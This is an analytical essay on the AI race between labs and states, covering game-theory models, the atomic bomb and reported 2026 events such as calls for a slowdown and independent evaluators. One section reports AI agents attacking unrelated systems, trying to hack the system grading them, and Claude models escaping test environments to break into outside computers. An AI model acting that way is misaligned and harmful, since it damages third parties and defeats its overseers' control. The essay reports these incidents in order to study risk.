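In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not launch a first strike survives. Waiting is then worth about zero, so D no longer cancels. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, a first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war is less tempting to start. With the same numbers, the threshold is 12 when D is 10 and 102 when D is 100.

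### Racing because the rival is careless

So far, both states have had the same chance of building a safe AGI. Tan also considered a state that believes it is more careful than its rival. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm the state expects to prevent by deploying its safer AGI before its rival deploys a more dangerous one. Suppose the state gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 40 percent chance. When D is 10, the premium is 1, which cancels the cost of deploying, so the state wants to be first if AGI has any value to it. When D is 100, the premium is 10, and the state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

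The people who fear disaster most can therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they also think their rivals are careless. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of several AI companies, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI with the stated aim of countering what he saw as misaligned AI at OpenAI and Google.

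Tan concluded that "warning shots", meaning limited disasters that people survive, would not stop the race. A warning shot might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect who wants to deploy first. If each thought itself the more careful, it would make them hurry. Tan thought such a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs:

- Regulators could require a deposit from anyone who deploys AGI, and keep it if independent experts had not certified the system as safe. To make the leader's interests match those of both states together, the deposit would have to be 2D. Tan acknowledged that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.
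- The winner could promise to share the proceeds. With D at 10, giving the follower about 45 percent would raise the value at which a state wants to deploy first from 2 to 22, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for both together.
- Inspections could show each state that its rival was still far from AGI, so neither would have to rush. But they could also cause a last-minute sprint by revealing that one side was about to succeed.

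The conclusion about warning shots doesn't fully follow even within the model. The size of the disaster cancels out of the condition for wanting to deploy first, but the condition still depends on π, the probability that AGI is aligned. If an accident convinced both states that π was 10 percent rather than 50, they would want to deploy first only if V were above 10, instead of above 2. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore slow the race.

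### What if nobody deploys?

Tan's result also depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. In the model, a state chooses between deploying first and letting its rival deploy first. Tan justifies this by treating the race as already under way, with the rival accelerating whatever the state does. The state's decision then affects who wins, but it affects whether there is a disaster only if one side is more careful than the other.

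The picture changes if both states can wait. Take V = 5 and D = 10, with the other numbers as before:

- Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 10 = −5.
- If neither deploys, each gets 0.

A state should try to deploy first if it is sure its rival will deploy, since −3.5 is better than −5, but it should wait if it is sure its rival will wait, so the game is a stag hunt. Suppose a state is certain to be first if it deploys, and it puts the chance of its rival waiting at q. Waiting is then worth −5(1 − q), which is better than −3.5 if q is above 30 percent.

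If D were 100, deploying first would be worth −48.5 and following −50, so a 3 percent chance that the rival would wait would be enough to justify waiting. As in the RAND game, a worse disaster makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

The kind of game depends on how valuable AGI is. With D at 10, and an even chance of being first if both states rush, the possibilities are as follows:

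| Value of AGI | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival will deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait | Wait | Neither state deploys |
| 2 to 12 | Wait | Deploy | Stag hunt |
| 12 to 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Both expect to gain from racing |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt. As Tan found, this region grows with D, so when D is larger, two states that trusted each other would both hold back in more situations.

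Waiting may also be worth more than 0. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment, π, rises as researchers spend longer on safety. If waiting together raised π from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of deploying first would rise from −3.5 to 2.5.

Other changes to the numbers support Tan's argument. The paper describes losing the race as a loss of sovereignty, but its formulas don't count this as a harm and give a follower who survives a payoff of zero. If domination by the winner counted as a harm of 10, following would be worth −10 when D is 10, and a state would need to be 65 percent sure that its rival would wait before it waited too. This is the fear of being exploited that Jervis describes. A state that gave its rival a 40 percent chance of building an aligned AGI, and itself 50 percent, would need to be about 42 percent sure even if domination were not counted as a harm.

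Planners sometimes leave mutual restraint out of their analysis for no good reason. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but he preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

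### The atomic bomb

The race for the atomic bomb is the best-known race that began in fear. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany might be working on one. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

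The story supports the idea that fear of a rival can start a dangerous project. But that fear cannot explain why the project continued in 1945, when nobody else was close to a bomb. The United States was still at war with Japan, had a use for the weapon, and had already spent enormous sums on it. An AI lab that began building because it feared a careless rival might also find other reasons to continue if the rival dropped out.

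After Hiroshima, the bomb's power was common knowledge. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs under the American plan, while the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could be sure that nobody else was building them. Neither government accepted the risk of going first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

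This counts against the strong version of the common-knowledge claim, which says that decision-makers will act on a danger once they all openly recognise it. But the superpowers could still agree on some limits. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and began to limit their missiles in 1972, when each could use satellites to check on the other.

The Soviet test started another argument in the United States, over whether to rush to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought that America would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The programme's supporters, who won the argument, thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

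One difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that a misaligned AI would threaten the state that built it. The United States was in little danger from its own bombs while it was the only country that had them, because a bomb does not pursue aims of its own. A government that took the threat from its own AI seriously would have less reason to want to be first than President Truman had.

Checking an agreement would also be harder with AI, as Dasdan argued. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a paper included in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear programmes are largely separate from the rest of the economy and need specialised facilities that outsiders can observe. The same AI model may write advertisements and plan attacks, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and commercial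 secrets to find out what it was for.

Losing might also be less disastrous than Tan assumes. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not end the protection that nuclear weapons give. A state planning to use AGI to destroy every enemy missile could never test the plan in real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so it could risk waiting a little longer. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, pointed out that what leaders believe matters more than the facts. A government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons might still attack first.

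### What governments have done about AI

In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's survival was therefore at stake in the race. He also asked whether humanity would avoid destroying itself along the way, and hoped that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. A Chinese official would have reason, by the same argument, to prevent that lead.

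President Trump has adopted the language of the AI race, but less of the worry about self-destruction. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* quotes him as saying that "America is going to win it".

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it has tightened the rules several times since. The American government says it is keeping the chips from China's military. China has put more money into making its own chips, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Each government can call its actions defensive, as Britain and Germany could with their navies.

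But the chip controls are poor evidence that warnings about misalignment speed up the race. The first set came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. American officials worried about what China would do with AI it controlled, and they would probably have restricted the chips even if nobody had mentioned AI escaping control.

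RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to showing how each kind of fear affects decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had asked for government support after passing a threshold it said amounted to AGI. They had to advise the American president on how to respond.

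Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety risks were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

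The exercises suggest that fear of AI itself pushes people towards cooperation, while fear of a rival with AI pushes them towards a race. This is the opposite of what Tan's saviour premium predicts. But the participants already held different opinions, so the exercises do not show what would happen if new evidence made the same people more afraid. Everyone also played on the American side, so no Chinese team had to decide whether to believe an American offer.

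Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each state is unsure what the other can do and may miscalculate. She argued that a fast and open race could shorten that period and give both sides the same picture of the risks. Miles Brundage replied, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, and said that AI companies were already doing this. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but states that believe the winner will take everything have good reason to keep their progress secret.

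### The request to pause code-breaking research

A case from late 2026 shows how the same concerns can be a reason both to speed up the race and to slow it down. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

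The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the American government, had been worried for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

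Accounts of what the labs did next differ. The joint statement announced no pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every lab had paused. But two people familiar with the matter said that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November.

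If those sources are right, three fierce competitors stopped a promising line of research within months of recognising the danger. They did so without any public alarm, since the public knew nothing about it until December. The government could speak to each company separately and had enough power over them to be taken seriously. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

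The pause was much easier to arrange than one on AGI would be. It covered one subject and left the labs free to keep building more capable models. The NSA also saw it as serving the national interest, because it might keep a weapon out of China's hands. Nobody asked the United States to give up anything in return for Chinese restraint, and nobody could make Chinese labs stop.

Critics raised that problem at once. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told reporters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an essay by the computer scientist Goldwasser (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend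 on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay in their own statement.

One of Geo News's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. The comparison exaggerates the setback, since the pause did not stop Anthropic's other work. But it shows how quickly a short delay in work on one subject can start to look like losing the race.

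The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, but anyone who read their warnings learned that the weaknesses existed and that AI could find them. A foreign lab that had not thought it worthwhile to search for them now had a reason to start.

The warning was still useful because people could act on it. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Once everyone has switched, a country that holds back from this research will have much less to fear from one that doesn't.

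*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed something similar for AGI. It argued that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could get through the transition whoever was ahead. That could reduce the fear of coming second, but it would do less about misalignment, because a country that could withstand a rival's AI might still lose control of its own.

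## What happened when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival frontier labs said publicly, within nine hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. Each could see what the others had written, and knew that the others could too. If a lack of common knowledge about the danger had been the main thing stopping them from acting, their behaviour should have changed soon afterwards. Their actions between then and early December are the closest thing to a real test of the claim. The test is imperfect because nobody knows what would have happened if they had kept quiet, and because the evidence about AI was changing at the same time.

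### Earlier agreements about the danger

Some of these leaders had acknowledged the danger together before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and governments held more summits. But neither document included a call to slow down, and the labs continued to race each other.

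The Future of Life Institute had gone further in March 2023, when its open letter asked labs to stop training the most powerful models for six months. No leading lab agreed to pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

The statement on extinction publicly listed people who were worried, so it should probably have had more effect if the strong version of the common-knowledge claim were right. A defender of the claim could answer that signing one sentence about extinction didn't make it respectable to propose slowing down. That answer no longer worked by September 2026, because AI company leaders had called for a slowdown themselves.

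### The summer of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that labs might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

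Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing them before the government got involved.

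From then on, anyone at a frontier lab could know that many senior people at rival labs were worried, and that those people knew the same about them. But *Pacing the Frontier* attributed the lack of action to the intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only if it was international. None of these statements mentioned colleagues who were afraid of looking foolish, though people with that fear would have been the least likely to sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

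Over the same summer, several labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The most serious case became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

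Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed an incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

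These incidents were about as close to a fire alarm as AI had come. They were public and involved several companies. As Yudkowsky had predicted, people could still dispute what the incidents meant. Amodei noted that people could dismiss the worst one by saying that it did little damage or that it was one company's failure. He urged every frontier lab to act as though it had happened to them.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. As with the Challenger launch, the people in charge had heard the warnings and gone ahead, so the problem there was not that worried employees had stayed silent.

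Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned. In a BBC interview quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Coxon said there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future if progress did not slow down. The executives' agreement came within days of the resignation.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk quoted the essay an hour later and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 Altman agreed that the labs needed to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

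Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

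He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not propose stopping. He proposed starting with independent evaluators working inside each lab, then seeking coordination among companies in democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depended on other people.

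These leaders had hidden little of what they thought, although the speed of the endorsements makes it look as if they had been hiding a view until one of them spoke. Amodei had signed the July statement. Altman had told Fortune the day before the essay appeared that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public that year. Days earlier, OpenAI had published a post supporting international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Musk's endorsement was the surprising one because, as Berkowitz noted, he had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

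Amodei's explanation for his change of mind also has little to do with what other people thought. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Studying alignment on the models of that period was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive and hack, so researchers could learn from them. This new evidence is enough to explain what he did, although people don't reliably know their own motives, as the students in the smoke-filled room showed, and few chief executives would admit to having been embarrassed.

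The agreement was also incomplete. ABC News reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. As soon as he did, a lab that wanted to slow down only if all its rivals did had a reason to keep going.

### Washington and Beijing reply

The Trump adviser David Sacks responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Berkowitz quoted him as writing, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The White House's science adviser similarly told labs that they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026).

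Daring a lab to go first is a poorer test of sincerity than it sounds, because in a stag hunt an honest lab may refuse just as a cynical one would. The dare is a better test for measures that require little sacrifice or protect the lab that takes them, since an honest lab would have no reason to wait for others before adopting them.

Trump rejected a slowdown. TechRadar quoted him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

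Members of Congress were more receptive, with elections 51 days away. Berkowitz reported that some begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that they could act, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause. By the end of November, however, the states were still leading on AI regulation and Amodei was still proposing what a federal law might contain, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

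TechRadar reported that China's government had called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

Amodei's essay had given Chinese officials something to object to. It described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world. It also proposed that democracies slow down by no more than the length of their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This is a sensible precaution to an American reader, but a Chinese official could read it as a plan for the United States to become safer while staying ahead. A public statement of alarm did nothing to resolve this security dilemma.

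The two governments did agree on one practical measure, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the White House announced when Xi Jinping visited Washington at the end of September. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. The channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either of them builds.

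Days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that firms building frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino described:

- controls on what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
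- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they accepted no new legal requirements and no limit on speed. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

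### What the labs did

Anthropic acted first on evaluators, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Altman had called the proposal a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

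METR published its first findings on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose any removals.

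Anthropic used that right heavily in a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a reasonable thing to want, but it makes it harder to use evaluators to end a race. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested outside evaluators so that each firm could learn quickly whether its rival was breaking away. But the facts a rival would need to judge whether Anthropic was speeding up may also help that rival catch up. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing a verdict and keeping the evidence private, as METR largely did. Rivals then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR needs similar access to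 them.

The strongest evidence of actual restraint came on 30 November in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay mostly about legislation. Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Lotz reported that no security incident had forced the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it.

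He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He called the waiting period experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei argued that a six-week delay was a lot in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two labs were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. The delay is better evidence than any of the statements because Anthropic could lose something by it. Anthropic also adopted this limit without waiting for its rivals, which a lab in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should never do.

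The delay can also be read less favorably. Anthropic would gain from protecting its weights even if it did not care about catastrophe, because a thief could sell them or build on them. Outsiders had not seen the model, so they could not tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Amodei also disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

If Geo News's sources were right about the pause in code-breaking research, a private request from a powerful government did more to slow that research than a public agreement among the labs did to slow AI in general.

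OpenAI gave up less by delaying its listing than it seemed to. Altman said the company would wait to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu). Staying private may make it easier to spend on safety, because the company doesn't have to answer to public shareholders every quarter, but OpenAI could also spend the $30 billion on more capable models.

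On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

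### What continued

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Neither lab had promised to stop releasing models, and both had presumably begun work on these before September, so the releases are weak evidence that the leaders were insincere. But they show that the agreement had changed little for customers or competitors.

There were signs that the underlying research was getting faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR analysed figures that OpenAI had published on its models' loss, which measures their errors in predicting text they have not seen. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Most of the period since early 2026 came before Amodei's essay, so the calculation cannot show whether anyone slowed down afterwards. But with progress this fast,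 a lab could slow down somewhat, truthfully say it was pacing itself, and still be moving faster than it had two years earlier.

Altman wrote that progress would continue to be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". ABC News also quoted him as saying that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could otherwise go, so a rival cannot check whether it has kept its promise to go slower, and has little reason to slow down in return.

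### Why it was expensive to slow down

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. A company with such large commitments must grow quickly to pay for them, and customers can easily move to a rival with a better model.

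Selling shares adds to the pressure. In its leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the directors believe. But once it was public, investors could not say they hadn't been told, and the company still went on to sell its shares.

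In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for pacing it. The company had just completed two profitable quarters and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading firm has an obvious interest in rules that keep every firm in its current position. Even supposing that Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not want the industry to regulate itself.

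But a leading firm may have an honest reason to slow down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger is great enough, slowing down alone is worthwhile for a firm that is ahead, but not for one that is level with its rival. Anthropic's position in the race therefore makes its delay easier to explain, but doesn't settle whether the motive was safety or advantage.

Amodei thinks a successful lab can improve the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He acknowledged a tension in this, because the lab has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the labs closely, argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the tradeoff is not worth it, because Anthropic's attempt to lead prompts others to race towards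 superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and even the best practices are woefully inadequate.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a promise by several labs to delay their next models could look like such an agreement even if safety were the only motive. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported.

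They were probably both right, about different things. Each lab can hire evaluators or postpone a model by itself, but it would take a legal risk by agreeing with its rivals that they will all postpone. In a stag hunt, that agreement is what would make postponing worthwhile. The government that could remove that risk was led by a president who opposed slowing down.

### How the explanations fared

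The explanations for inaction predicted different things about a moment like this one.

| What was holding action back | What should follow open agreement among leaders | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common knowledge | Leaders who had been waiting for one another slow down | They adopted or promised more checks, but announced no joint limit on training or release |
| A race | Leaders voice concern and keep building until they can rely on their rivals | They kept building and asked for coordination; Anthropic delayed one model alone |
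| Disagreement over remedies | A fight over what to do | Zuckerberg, Trump and Beijing all objected to the calls for a slowdown |
| Diffuse costs and concentrated profits | Public concern rises, then lobbying outlasts it | Concern rose; it was too early to see whether it would last |
| Weak regulators | Governments make rules that nobody can enforce | The White House accepted voluntary promises |
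| Motivated disbelief | People who profit from AI deny the danger | Several of those with the most to lose raised the alarm themselves |

The race explanation fits these events best. It predicted that company leaders would sound sincerely alarmed and keep building, and it matches what the July signatories had written about their own position. Motivated disbelief fits the lab leaders worst, though it may describe other people who profit from AI. The events barely tested the weak-regulation explanation, because the White House had the power to push for stricter rules and chose not to. Its officials objected mainly that China would catch up, which is the race explanation applied to countries.

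Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, Altman promised to follow, and 17 days later six companies accepted the principle of independent evaluation. Common knowledge may have helped here, because seeing rivals accept the idea could have made it easier to adopt. But a lab can accept outside evaluation without falling behind, and the break-ins over the summer had given every lab a reason to want it whatever its rivals did.

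These months also didn't show whether the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a leader who hoped that only rivals would slow down would have called for coordination as readily as a sincere one. Posting agreement on social media requires no sacrifice, and game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Musk asked for a pause in 2023 and founded a lab the same year, which is a reason to discount them.

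The US and Chinese governments never took part in the agreement. Trump denied that AI threatened humanity, so the White House lacked belief in the danger, and knowing more about other people's worries might not have changed that. Xi's remark about human control leaves more doubt about what Chinese leaders privately think. The events of September therefore tested whether common knowledge among lab leaders was enough to make them slow down together while both governments wanted to win, and over less than three months it was not.

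Three months is short compared with the time it takes to plan and train a frontier model. The models that labs decide to train next will be better evidence. Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone its own models again if it needed to, but that promise will be much harder to keep if a rival releases something better in the meantime.

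## Why does agreement on the danger not settle the remedy?

Even if the US and Chinese governments and every frontier lab had agreed in September 2026 that the danger was real, they would still have had to choose what to do about it. People who fear the loss of control over AI have proposed everything from more testing to a worldwide halt lasting decades. A group can agree that racing is the worst option and still keep racing because its members prefer different alternatives.

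### Two agreements, each with a favourite

Suppose two countries both want to stop racing. Country 1 has the better labs and prefers pacing, which would let it stay ahead. Country 2 prefers a ban on more capable models, which would keep its rival from pulling further ahead. If they back different plans, they reach no agreement and keep racing.

| | Country 2 backs pacing | Country 2 backs a ban |
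|---|---|---|
| Country 1 backs pacing | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Country 1 backs a ban | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both agreements are Nash equilibria, but the countries prefer different ones, unlike the hunters in a stag hunt. The countries can know the whole table, and know that they both know it, and still not know which agreement to back.

There is also an equilibrium in which each side backs its own favourite three-quarters of the time. They agree only 37.5 percent of the time and get 1.75 each on average. Either side would do better if both backed the other's plan, which would give it 2. Common knowledge would solve this problem only if it singled out one plan, for example because everyone expected a particular draft treaty to be the basis for talks.

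### Three factions and no majority

With more than two options, a legislature can get stuck even when everyone in it accepts the danger and votes honestly. Imagine three factions of equal size:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
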